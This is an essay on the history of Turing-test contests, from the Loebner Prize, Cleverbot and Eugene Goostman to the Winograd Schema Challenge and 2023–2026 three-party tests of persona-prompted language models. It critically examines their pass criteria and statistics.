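Epstein drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Weintraub's. In a speech after the event, he said the day had taught him that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Neither conclusion was justified, because the advertisement ignored both the restrictions and the committee's pass criterion, and Epstein judged a whole field by six programs, almost all from amateurs. *Discover* reported that the museum had boasted of over 130 requests for application forms, but Epstein admitted that not many more than six programs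 had entered.

### Shieber's case against the prize

Shieber argued that restricting the topic destroyed the logic of the test. Turing chose conversation because it allows a judge to bring in almost any human activity, so a machine that copes with whatever the judge raises has shown a very general ability. Success on one topic of the programmer's choosing does not show that ability, and therefore does not support the conclusion that the machine is intelligent.

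He also doubted that anyone could enforce the restriction. Before the contest, the committee and referees tried to work out what a judge could ask on the topic of Washington, DC. Asking whether the city has any zoos seemed acceptable, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket was clearly a trick. Questions about marmosets in Washington were odd unless the marmosets were in the zoo, and one referee thought even those questions were off the topic. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people had been calling the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare, while the referees worried about whether the question was allowed. She needed to know about politics as well as the play, so the posted topic had done little to limit the knowledge a good answer required.

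Shieber also objected to awarding the prize every year. He compared it with the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which a British engineer established in 1959 and a team won in 1977. He thought that prize worked because the science already existed and the task was only just out of reach. He imagined a yearly prize for human-powered flight beginning in 1492, before anyone understood wings. The first winner has springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the wing, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and after 25 years the head of the committee announces there has been little progress.

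The second contest, in December 1992, fit the comparison. Only three programs entered, and Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women". "Bigger springs had prevailed," Shieber wrote in a postscript. He wanted the prize money to go to important discoveries instead, chosen by a committee and awarded only in years when one deserved it.

Shieber thought better rules would not solve the problem. The US defence research agency DARPA sponsored yearly tests of programs that extracted information from messages. The tasks were carefully limited, but Shieber saw entrants there also turning to keyword-spotting and other shortcuts. He concluded that behavioural tests of intelligence were "either too hard for a prize or too rewarding of incidentals".

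### The prize's defenders

Loebner answered Shieber in *why a loebner prize*. He wrote that his main purpose was to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades without running it. He believed that his first contest was the first formal trial of the test, although Colby's colleagues had let psychiatrists question PARRY twelve years earlier. He also argued that a dependable yearly prize would give entrants time for long-term work, because there would always be another contest. In reply to Shieber's point about springs, he joked that early research on them might have spared Mozart the sore backside he got from riding to Vienna in a mail coach, to show that research often proves useful in ways nobody intended.

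The list of winners mostly supports Shieber. Weintraub won four of the first five contests. Richard Wallace's program ALICE won in 2000, 2001 and 2004 by matching what people typed to a very long list of prepared answers. Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) called ALICE "Eliza on steroids" and reported that it kept no memory of what the user had typed earlier. Loebner's claim that running the test would teach people about it has better support. Epstein says his committee was slow to realise that Turing had not specified an outcome anyone could interpret, and had to invent one.

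Epstein and Dennett both defended the contest as a source of evidence about people. Epstein thought it taught at least as much about the failings of judges as about those of computers. Dennett told Shieber that it would teach little about AI for a long time, but something about social psychology. Shieber replied, correctly, that nobody had designed it as a controlled experiment. This limits what anyone can conclude from the mistakes about Clay, for example, because her expertise and her way of sending replies both made her look like a machine.

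Dennett and Daniel Bobrow proposed a preliminary round, like the compulsory figures in ice skating. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or follow arguments with unstated premises, before they could compete in the final. Loebner refused, and Dennett resigned. He later wrote that passing the Turing test took "too much Disney and not enough science" to interest serious laboratories. Loebner recalled in a message to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad that the whole committee "resigned en masse" (Loebner 2001).

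Marvin Minsky, the MIT professor and AI pioneer, was more hostile. He called the prize "obnoxious and stupid", according to an earlier instalment in Salon (2003), and offered a cash prize to anyone who could persuade Loebner to abolish it. Loebner joked that this made Minsky a co-sponsor.

Salon's reporter sided with Loebner, arguing that AI researchers had promised machines that could converse, failed to build them and then dismissed conversation as mimicry. Dennett answered that a laboratory might spend years on a program that really understood language and lose to a hobbyist's tricks, because the rules did not test the programs hard enough. This was a strong argument against the 1991 rules, but it was weaker by 2003 because judges could then ask whatever they liked. In a letter to the magazine, Loebner (2003) noted that the "horrible rule" restricting conversation had been dropped, and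 asked how his contest now differed from the one Turing had described.

### New rules and different medals

The organisers lifted the topic restriction in 1995, according to Shah (2009), who later coordinated one of the contests. Weintraub won again that year. From 2004 to 2007 the contest used three-party tests, in which judges had more than twenty minutes with a program and a human side by side. The judges in those years included Ned Block, who had argued in 1981 that a giant look-up table could pass the Turing test.

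With the committee gone, Loebner made the top prize harder to win by requiring the winner to handle sound and images as well as text. *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize* (Powers, 1998) describes the three medals then on offer. Each year's winner got bronze and a small cash prize, silver came with $25,000, and gold came with the original $100,000. Powers notes that nobody had yet defined the audio-visual test, and suggests giving each contestant an object to examine and talk about, as children do at show-and-tell.

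Later descriptions of the medals differ, especially for gold. They include *'Chatterbots' Fail to Fool the Judges* (de Aenlle, 2001), a newspaper report on that year's contest; *Loebner Prize 2006* (2005), Loebner's rules for the 2006 contest; a 2008 TechNewsWorld news report; and *Loebner Prize* (University of Exeter, 2011), the host's web page for that year's contest.

| Source | Silver medal | Gold medal |
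|---|---|---|
| Powers, 1998 | Pass an ordinary typed Turing test | Pass an audio-visual test, open only to programs that can fool half the judges |
| de Aenlle, 2001 | Fool half the judges in text | Sound and look like a person as well |
| Loebner's rules for 2006 | Seem more human than two different people, to two of four judges | Not defined |
| TechNewsWorld, 2008 | Fool half the judges | Process sound and images as well as text |
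| University of Exeter, 2011 | Fool the judges (number not stated) | Give responses "indistinguishable from a human" |

Part of the explanation may be that a different institution ran the contest almost every year, and each new committee had to start from scratch. Loebner denied meddling, but the terms of his gift required the rules to be acceptable to him.

The rules for 2006 were the most precise, but they made silver depend heavily on luck. Each program would face four judges and be paired with a different human each time. After 27 minutes with a pair, the judge would divide 100 points between the program and the human, with no ties allowed. A program would win silver if it outscored the human in at least two of its four pairings.

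Suppose the four judges decide independently and cannot tell the program from a human. Each then has a 50% chance of picking the program as the human. The probability that at least two do so, which would earn the program silver and $25,000 for passing the Turing test, is 11/16, or 69%, so the program would miss the prize 31% of the time. A program that each judge had only a 30% chance of picking would still get silver 35% of the time (1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup> − 4 × 0.3 × 0.7<sup>3</sup>).

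The human foils did not always help the judges either. At the 2001 contest, in London, a judge told a hidden partner that it was making mistakes and asked if it was feeling all right. The partner, who was human according to de Aenlle, answered "I need oil". One judge wondered whether the humans were deliberately imitating computers. Wallace, who won that year with ALICE, thought the contest was flawed because judges who knew they were hunting for a robot asked aggressive questions. Turing had wanted judges to hunt for the machine, so Wallace's objection also applied to the Turing test itself.

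### Elbot and the 30% mark

The University of Reading hosted the 2008 contest, which Kevin Warwick organised and Huma Shah coordinated. They shortened the final to match Turing's forecast, so each judge had five minutes to hold two conversations at once, one with a program and one with a human. The winner, Fred Roberts's program Elbot, fooled 3 of the 12 judges. The programs Eugene Goostman and Ultra Hal fooled one judge each.

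TechNewsWorld reported that a program had to convince 30% of the judges that it was human to pass the Turing test, and that Elbot had come very close with 25%. The organisers used the same mark. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel-paired imitation game* (Shah and Warwick, 2010) describes it as Turing's pass rate and reports that no machine reached it. If Elbot had convinced one more judge, its score would have been 33% and the organisers could have announced a pass. Elbot would still have missed the silver medal, which Loebner had created for passing an ordinary Turing test, because that required convincing half the judges.

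With only 12 judges, the result could hardly show whether Elbot passed under either rule. The 95% interval for Elbot's true rate of fooling judges runs from about 5% to 57%, which includes both the 30% and 50% thresholds.

From 2010, judges had 25 minutes with each pair. Loebner (2010) announced the 2011 contest, the twenty-first, under the slogan "The First Turing Test". At that contest, in Exeter, four adult judges identified the machine every time, as did four schoolboys who had only ten minutes with each program. But the two panels ranked the programs very differently. Bruce Wilcox's Rosette came first with the adults and last with the boys, so which program was judged most human depended on the panel.

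### The last contests

From 2014 to 2018 the contest took place at Bletchley Park, where Turing had worked as a codebreaker during the Second World War. In 2017 the organisers began sending messages whole instead of one character at a time, so programs could no longer benefit from imitating a human typist, which had helped PC Therapist in 1991.

For the 2019 event, at Swansea University, the organisers dropped the human foils and the traditional judging panel, so it was no longer a Turing test. Over four days, members of the public, including schoolchildren, talked to seventeen programs, knowing they were programs, and voted for their favourites. Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won, giving him a record fifth victory. No contest followed, and the prize was defunct by 2020, though it is unclear exactly why. The original plan was to end the contest when a program won the $100,000 prize, but no program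 ever won that or the silver medal.

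## Cleverbot in 2011 and Eugene Goostman in 2014

While the Loebner Prize's silver medal went unclaimed, two programs became famous for passing Turing tests elsewhere. Cleverbot's test took place at a festival in India in 2011. Eugene Goostman's took place at the Royal Society in London in 2014 and was run by Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah, who had also run the 2008 Loebner contest.

### Cleverbot's 59.3%

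Cleverbot, by the British programmer Rollo Carpenter, replies with lines that its users have typed, whereas ELIZA and PARRY used lines written by their programmers. Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human* reports that it had stored about 65 million conversations with visitors to its website. When someone types "How are you?", the program looks up what people answered when they got that message before. There may be tens of thousands of answers, so it also compares words and phrases from earlier in the conversation and picks the answer that fits best. The online version searched its database three times for each reply, and the contest version searched 42 times.

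Cleverbot is a crude, working version of the machine Ned Block imagined in 1981, which stored every sensible conversation in advance. Cleverbot doesn't need a complete list because it looks for a near match among past conversations with people. But consecutive replies can come from people with different ages, homes and opinions.

Cleverbot's test took place on 3 September 2011 at the Techniche festival in Guwahati. According to IOL's *A computer that's as clever as a human*, 30 volunteers each typed to a hidden partner for four minutes. Half were paired with Cleverbot and half with a human. An audience followed the conversations on large screens and cast 1,334 votes, which rated Cleverbot 59.3% human and the human partners 63.3% human.

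IOL took Cleverbot's 59.3% score to mean that 59.3% of the voters thought it was human, and Live Science wrote that it had fooled 59% of the people who talked to it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* (2014) reported that 1,334 people had each chatted with Cleverbot for four minutes. But Guinness World Records' *Highest score in a live Turing test* describes the votes as ratings from 0 to 10, with anything above 5 counting as a pass. If so, 59.3% is an average rating of 5.93, which doesn't show how many people Cleverbot fooled. If every voter had given it 6, it would have scored 60% without any of them being sure it was human.

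One strength of the test was that the same audience also rated humans. Turing's own standard was a comparison between machine and human, and a gap of four points is small. However, the voters only watched, like the psychiatrists who read PARRY's transcripts in 1972. They also all voted on the same few conversations, so two or three dull human participants could have lowered the human score enough to close most of the gap.

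Carpenter was fairly careful in his claims. The Kurzweil Library's *Software tricks people into thinking it is human* (2011), a summary of a New Scientist report, reports his claim that Cleverbot had passed or "come very close". A blog post, *Cleverbot* (2012), quotes him as adding, "But there is no universal test." He also thought that passing would show an ability to imitate intelligence without proving that the software had any, according to Physics Today's *Software passes Turing test* (2011). Shah asked whether the participants had used a chatbot before, since people who had would know what faults to look for.

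Later results suggest that the format helped Cleverbot a great deal. *Rosette Wins Loebner Prize 2011* (mikejuk, 2011) reports that a cut-down version did poorly at the Loebner Prize the following month. In 2014, when judges questioned Cleverbot themselves alongside a human, 28 out of 30 identified it as a machine.

### Eugene Goostman and the near miss of 2012

Vladimir Veselov and Eugene Demchenko began developing Eugene Goostman in Saint Petersburg in 2001. The program plays a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, Ukraine, with a guinea pig and a gynaecologist father. University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) quotes Veselov's explanation that the boy can claim to know anything, but his age "makes it perfectly reasonable that he doesn't know everything". PARRY's paranoia had similarly excused its strange replies.

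Warwick and Shah tested Eugene Goostman at Bletchley Park on 23 June 2012, a hundred years after Turing's birth, with 30 judges, 25 human foils and five programs. Eugene won with 29%, and Popular Science's *Simulated 13-Year-Old Boy “Eugene Goostman” Wins Largest-Ever Turing Test* (2012) reported that the programs had nearly reached Turing's threshold. Shah (2014), in *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, gives the figure as 29.17%, which is what 7 wrong verdicts in 24 tests would produce. One more wrong verdict would have made it 33%, and the organisers could have announced a pass two years earlier than they did. Shah's post also credits Eugene with fooling 25% of the judges in 2008, but that was Elbot's score.

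The 2012 figure is hard to compare with the 2014 figure. Shah, Warwick and colleagues, in *Fundamental Artificial Intelligence*, describe a mixture of formats in which some judges faced two programs at once, or two humans. The numbers work out at 24 three-party tests for each program. In about half of those, the other partner was also a program, so the judge had no human to compare it with.

The team wanted to know which test format was harder for machines. In three-party tests, where a judge compared a program with a human, the five programs fooled judges in 8 of 60 tests (13%). When a judge talked to one program alone, the programs fooled the judge in 5 of 30 tests and left the judge unsure in 2 more, a combined 23%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the three-party test was harder. They were probably right, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

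### Ten verdicts out of thirty

The 2014 event took place at the Royal Society on 6 and 7 June. The second day was the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death. The event had 30 judges, 30 human foils and five programs. Each judge held five three-party tests, one with each program, so Eugene was tested 30 times. In each test, the judge typed to a program and a human at the same time and had five minutes for both conversations. In the transcripts that Warwick and Shah later published, the judges sent Eugene between four and nine messages each.

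Ten of the 30 judges failed to identify Eugene as a machine. The university's pass criterion was "more than 30%", based on Turing's forecast. Nine judges would have been exactly 30%, and Eugene would have narrowly missed again.

The uncertainty is far larger than that margin. A 95% interval takes in every true rate *p* that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result:

|0.333 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ 30)

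The limits are 0.192 and 0.512, so the result is compatible with a program that escapes identification anywhere from about a fifth to about half of the time.

Eugene was also the best of five programs. Elbot scored 27%, JFred 20%, Ultra Hal 13% and Cleverbot 7%, so the five went unidentified in 30 of 150 tests, or 20%. If each had a true rate of 20% and the verdicts were independent, at least one would still have reached Eugene's 10 out of 30 in about 27% of such events.

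The university announced that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges that it was human, and Shah's post says the same. A year later, the organisers' own paper, *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), listed the ten verdicts behind that figure. Six judges marked Eugene as human and four marked it "unsure", an option printed on the score sheet. The university had defined a pass as being "mistaken for a human" more than 30% of the time, so Eugene failed with a score of 20%.

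Several other counts are possible from the same score sheets:

| What counts as a point for Eugene | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The judge got Eugene or the human foil wrong, or was unsure of either | 13 of 30 | 43% |
| The judge did not call Eugene a machine | 10 of 30 | 33% |
| The judge called Eugene human | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| The judge called Eugene human and the foil a machine | 2 of 30 | 7% |

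The organisers had told the judges that each pair contained one human and one machine, but many judges did not use this information. Four called both partners human. Two others were sure that one partner was human but still marked the other, Eugene, as "unsure", although it could only have been the machine.

Most later experimenters make the judge pick one partner as the human. Under that rule, the verdicts suggest that 20 judges would have picked the real human and 3 would have picked Eugene. The other 7 gave both partners the same verdict, so their choices can't be inferred. If those 7 had split evenly, Eugene's win rate would have been about 22%. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that judges picked ELIZA 23% of the time. The conditions differed, so the match may be a coincidence, but there is little evidence here that Eugene was much better than ELIZA,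 a program from 1966.

### How the program got its ten verdicts

One judge asked Eugene what it had eaten for breakfast. Eugene called this the "third degree" and said it would not answer such a provocative question. Shortly afterwards it asked about the judge's occupation, and then where the judge was from. It asked a version of that last question in all ten published conversations. Anyone comparing two of them would notice the repetition, but each judge talked to Eugene only once.

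Warwick and Shah think these questions worked because they let the program take over the conversation. They write that it often did less well against judges who kept control. They also credit its occasional spelling mistakes and its having a character at all.

Critics complained a great deal about the Eugene character, but the transcripts only partly support them. Eugene gave its age in one of the ten conversations and mentioned Ukraine in two. Yet four of the six judges who called it human marked it as a non-native speaker of English, and two of those four thought it was a teenager. Judges could apparently infer an excuse from its odd grammar, even when it hadn't told them the story.

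The human foils made it easier for the programs to pass as human. The organisers didn't pay the foils, and asked them to be themselves but not to reveal who they were. One judge, who was also talking to JFred, asked a foil for their name twice. Both times the foil typed that they didn't know, and the judge marked the foil as a machine and JFred as a man. The foil may have been following the instruction not to reveal their identity. Another foil was asked how many left hands they had and replied "The same as right hands". The judge gave that foil 20 out of 100 for human-like conversation.

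### The announcement and its first days

The University of Reading announced the result on Sunday 8 June, calling it a "historic milestone in artificial intelligence" that no computer had achieved before. Warwick expected some people to object that other programs had already passed, and he answered that this event had more simultaneous tests than any before it, independent verification and no restriction on topics. The lack of restrictions distinguished it from PC Therapist's success at the 1991 Loebner contest. The independent adjudicator, John Barnden of the University of Birmingham, could check the scores, but that did not settle whether 30% was the right pass mark.

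The original announcement also called Eugene a "supercomputer", though it was an ordinary chatbot. The university later corrected the word in a note at the foot of the page but did not change the claim that Eugene was the first to pass the Turing test.

Wikipedia's article on the Turing test usually had two or three thousand views a day, but on 9 June it had 71,578. The Christian Science Monitor reported that day that a program had passed "by just a hair", and added that Cleverbot had arguably done so three years earlier. Metro had already published an article denying that the program had passed, and BuzzFeed ran another. The Register asked the university for details but had received none when it went to press. The organisers had decided to publish the transcripts in academic papers, which took a year, so critics could not have known during the weeks of argument over the result that four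 of the ten judges had only been unsure.

### The objections

Murray Shanahan, a professor of computing at Imperial College London, disputed the claim in several interviews. The college's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* lists his reasons. He argued that the 30% figure was Turing's forecast, not his standard for passing, and that five minutes was too short. He also objected that the program scans for keywords and prints stock replies, and that its makers had bent the rules by giving it a character who could be expected to communicate badly.

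Shanahan added that Eugene would not have been first even under the organisers' rule, because PARRY had fooled about half of the psychiatrists in 1972. Those psychiatrists had only read transcripts. A 1979 result supports his point better, because PARRY did equally well against psychiatrists who questioned it themselves.

Stuart Shieber, the critic of the Loebner Prize, objected that the judges had correctly identified Eugene as a machine about two times in three, whereas with a machine that passed Turing's test they could do no better than guess. He also thought the program was no better than other chatbots and used the same tricks as ELIZA. When the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked it online whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, it put off answering and changed the subject.

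Other critics worried about the reputation of their field. The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the claim "a major overstatement", according to RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014), a repost of a press article. A more favourable comment from Leeds Beckett University (2014) accepted that Eugene had passed the test "in some form" and called this a considerable achievement, but said it was not AI.

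Veselov largely agreed with them. He had called the result remarkable in the university's announcement, but he told the press that his program was no leap forward for AI. "The program simply imitates a human, it doesn't answer trick questions," he said in the article RUSSOFT reposted. He added that people who know the program is a robot can definitely see that it is one. He had put further development on hold.

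### Warwick and Shah's defence

Warwick first answered that Turing had "clearly stated" the 30% mark. He and Shah gave a fuller answer in two papers, where they concede that Turing's sentence reads more like a prediction. They argue, however, that it is the only place where Turing gave figures for the test, so an organiser who wants to follow him has nothing else to use. Their argument leaves out the comparison with the man-and-woman game, which is also in Turing's paper and needs no figure.

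Warwick and Shah have a better argument for counting "unsure" verdicts. Turing wrote about the judge's chance of "making the right identification", and a judge who is unsure has not made one. So Eugene reached 33% on a literal reading of Turing's sentence, but failed the rule the university printed in its own announcement. Warwick and Shah also say they could have claimed 43% by counting mistakes about the foils. They declined, arguing that a machine should not gain points because its human rival did badly.

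Warwick and Shah fairly objected that critics who chatted with Eugene online and found it obvious already knew it was a program. *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* (Warwick and Shah, 2015) recalls an Oxford philosopher who took part in nine tests with his students in 2008 and wrote that telling the machines from the humans had been easy, although the group had been right in only five of the nine. Still, Aaronson's question about the shoebox would have worked just as well for a judge who didn't know whether the hidden partner was a program. Warwick and Shah themselves remark that the kind of factual questions judges had asked in earlier tests did not seem to appear in the ten transcripts.

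The second paper is mainly a reply to Shanahan, who had said that the test could not have been passed because human-level AI was still a long way off. Warwick and Shah combine this with Ray Kurzweil's prediction that human-level machines will lead to a "singularity" beyond human control. They joke that if both men were right, Eugene's programmers would be about to end the human race. They think passing the test has nothing to do with human-level intelligence and shows only that a machine can manage a short conversation.

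To prove the point, they describe a test at the Royal Society in which a technical fault kept Cleverbot silent for the full five minutes. The judge typed that silence was golden, got no reply and marked the partner "unsure". Under the organisers' scoring, this counted as a point for the machine, presumably one of the two that made up Cleverbot's 7%. They accept that a computer could pass by never replying, or even by being switched off.

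This works as an argument against reading too much into a pass, but it undermines their pass criterion at least as much. Kenneth Colby had concluded in the 1970s that a test must be weak if a bad program can pass it, and a program that is switched off can pass this one. The argument also leaves the milestone that the university had announced with very little significance.

Shah later gave up most of the claim. In June 2015 Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015) still called Eugene the first computer to pass. In October 2016 an interviewer for Cambridge University Press, which was publishing a book on the tests by Warwick and Shah, asked whether a machine had passed. Shah answered, "No, not in the sense that Turing would have envisaged," and said that the 2014 event had met only a first challenge, and even that depended on how one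 read a single statement of Turing's while ignoring its context. Shanahan had said much the same two years earlier. Shah's *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (2016), published the same week as the interview, attributes the angry reaction to everyone feeling that their own interpretation is the one Turing intended.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The psychologist Gary Marcus responded to the announcement in The New Yorker on 9 June by asking what should come after the Turing test. The computer scientist Hector Levesque had already proposed a candidate, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in 2010, partly because he thought contests such as the Loebner Prize were hard to judge. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers its history. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who co-wrote the paper, had helped Levesque develop the challenge.

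In the challenge, a machine reads a sentence and must identify what a pronoun refers to. There are no judges and no conversation. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

The pairing was meant to defeat tricks. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun will answer "the suitcase" both times and be right once. The examiners use only one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so the program will score 50% on average, the same as guessing. Any other rule that ignores the changed word fails in the same way. To get both sentences right, a program seemed to need some knowledge of what happens when people put things into containers.

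Levesque also excluded pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away. He ruled out a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because they were "pregnant" or "carcinogenic", since pills can't be pregnant. He also ruled out one about a racing car passing a school bus because it was going so "fast", since "racing car" and "fast" often appear together in print. Evasive answers like Eugene's would score no points on this test. People score around 95% on proper pairs, so about a hundred questions are enough to separate them from a program that guesses.

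The only contest took place at an AI conference in 2016, with six systems entered. The qualifying round consisted of 60 simpler pronoun problems, taken mostly from books and newspapers. The best system got 58% right, and most of the others did no better than chance because their programmers had supplied only the knowledge needed for the published examples.

Three years later the challenge was over. The first score better than chance on the original set of sentences, 57.1%, came in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). In May 2019 Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, and his colleagues reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 sentences. In November another team reached 90.1%. Both teams used language models, which learn from very large amounts of text without hand-written rules about objects such as trophies, and gave them extra training on similar pronoun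 problems.

Some of the sentences were easier than their writers had thought. A 2018 study found that simple word associations could solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. Word association points to the roof because people write about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. Another group of researchers argued that lenient scoring and training text that gave away some of the knowledge being tested had inflated the models' results. When they corrected for both, the scores fell significantly.

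Kocijan and colleagues concluded that solving the sentences is not a substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence". Other researchers had made this objection long before machines could pass the test, which weakens the charge that Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped to set it up, moved the goalposts by rejecting it once machines could pass. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". A year later, at a conference where Morgenstern presented the challenge, another researcher asked whether success at this alone would convince its creators that a system was intelligent.

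The challenge fixed several faults of the 2014 event. Its answers were right or wrong, so no organiser had to decide what "unsure" meant, and no human foil could spoil the comparison. The remaining problem was the questions. It was hard to check that each sentence required common sense, and good sentences were slow to write. Davis, who wrote most of the collection, managed about three pairs an hour in 2010. He wrote another 60 in 2015 for a planned contest but had not published them as of 2022, so they were one of the few sets that could not have appeared in any model's training text.

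## Controlled tests of language models, 2023 to 2026

The programs that defeated the Winograd Schema Challenge were early language models. By 2023 much larger ones could converse fluently on almost any topic, and researchers could recruit hundreds of people online to judge them. Several teams also preregistered their tests, filing their hypotheses and pass criterion before collecting any data. This made it hard to decide afterwards that an "unsure" counted in the machine's favour.

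### Two-party tests, 2023 and 2024

The largest test was an online game from AI21 Labs in which players chatted with a hidden partner for two minutes, then guessed whether it was a human or a bot. Jannai and colleagues report in *Human or Not?* (2023) that the game drew more than 1.5 million players and 10 million conversations in its first month. Players correctly identified human partners 73% of the time and mistook bots for humans 40% of the time.

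That is above Turing's forecast of 30%, but the format favoured the bots. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objects that two minutes allowed only four or five messages from each side. Players could also pretend to be bots, which would have made the humans harder to recognise.

Cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran smaller two-party tests. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, their best version of GPT-4 was judged human in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. In the later study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges talked to one partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time, real people 67% and ELIZA 22%. When the team repeated the test with students and a newer model, GPT-4o, the model was judged human in 77% of games, but the sample was only 63 games.

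A score of 54% looks like a pass under the 50% rule, but the same judges called real people human more often than that. A rough calculation shows what might have happened if each judge had met GPT-4 and a human foil together and formed the same impressions of them independently:

- In 31% of games (0.67 × 0.46) the judge would have thought the foil human and GPT-4 a machine.
- In 18% (0.54 × 0.33) the judge would have thought the reverse.
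- In the remaining 51% both partners would have given the same impression, and the judge would have had to guess.

GPT-4's win rate would then have been about 43.5%, which is 18 plus half of 51. Real judges would probably have caught it even more often, because they could have asked both partners the same question and compared the answers. A two-party score of 54% therefore shows that people easily mistake a program for a human, but they might still pick out the human if they could compare the two.

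### Three-party tests that GPT-4 failed

Two three-party tests appeared in early 2025, and versions of GPT-4 failed both badly. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Sharon Temtsin, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot and two colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions as exactly as they could. They set no time limit and kept people from computer science and philosophy departments out of the games with the machine. They ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo and another 37 in which a man imitated a woman, for the comparison Turing had asked for.

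One judge out of 37 picked GPT-4-Turbo as the human, a win rate of 3%, with the 95% interval extending up to about 14%. By Turing's standard, the model could have passed only if the men had fooled at most one judge in their own 37 games.

The other test, by Restrepo Echavarría, consisted of ten seven-minute games with ChatGPT-4. The judges were right in nine. Restrepo Echavarría calculated a probability of 0.98%, which is the chance of getting exactly nine out of ten right by tossing a coin. *A Rigorous Turing Test* describes this figure as the probability that ChatGPT-4 passes the Turing test, but the calculation doesn't give that probability. One win in ten games is compatible with a true win rate for ChatGPT-4 from under 1% to about 45%. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, rejected the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 had failed and defended the two-party test as an equally valid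 format.

The judges told Restrepo Echavarría that they had recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the human did. Earlier programs had the opposite problem, and PARRY's paranoia and Eugene Goostman's age excused their limited knowledge. A language model needs a reason to sound less knowledgeable and polished than it can.

### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Jones and Bergen gave their models such a reason with a persona prompt, instructions on which human character to play and how to write. They posted their results in March 2025 and published them with an additional experiment in the journal PNAS in May 2026, as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*.

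Jones and Bergen first ran an exploratory study of seven language models and five prompts to choose the persona. The best models were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and the best prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Picking the best of many candidates inflates its score if the same games are used to both choose and score it, as with Eugene Goostman, the best of five programs at a single event. Jones and Bergen avoided this by measuring the win rates in new games.

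They also tested both models with a shorter prompt that did not describe a character. It told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the judge it was human. It still gave the model a lot of help, including the human foils' instructions, recent news, and details that participants would know, such as their pay or the current psychology courses. The weak comparisons were ELIZA and GPT-4o, which received only the shorter prompt.

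The participants were 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the judge's human partner. The judge saw two conversations side by side, wrote first in both and had up to five minutes. Messages could not exceed 300 characters, and the programs' replies were delayed according to their length. At the end the judge had to pick one partner as the human.

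There were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. Each judge met a given persona-prompted model only once, so one easily fooled judge could not add several wins to that model's score. The table gives the win rates for these games and for a later experiment with 15-minute games.

| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
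| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | not tested |

The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without it, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly better than ELIZA in either group. GPT-4o, a somewhat newer model than GPT-4-Turbo, won only 21% of the time here without a persona. These results make GPT-4's failures in the other three-party tests less surprising.

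ELIZA's 23% is surprisingly high for a program that anyone can expose in a minute or two. Jones and Bergen found from the conversations that many judges had picked ELIZA as the human because it did not resemble the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude." People now expect a machine to be helpful and polite, which gives ELIZA a small advantage it did not have in 1966.

### What the judges asked

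In 61% of these games the judge made small talk about the partner's day or job, and in 50% the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19% the judge asked whether the partner was human. Only 12% included questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined when he had a judge ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move.

Judges who asked popular questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least accurate, probably because the models had learned from a huge amount of writing about such things. The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried to make the model drop its instructions. Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish in 1991 for exposing his own program, PC Therapist. Jones and Bergen caution that few judges tried these methods and that those who did may have been better judges anyway.

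When judges explained their verdicts, 27% of the explanations concerned style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, and 23% concerned the flow of the conversation. Judges did better when they considered how a partner handled questions, and they also did well when they judged a partner to be human for not knowing something that any AI would know.

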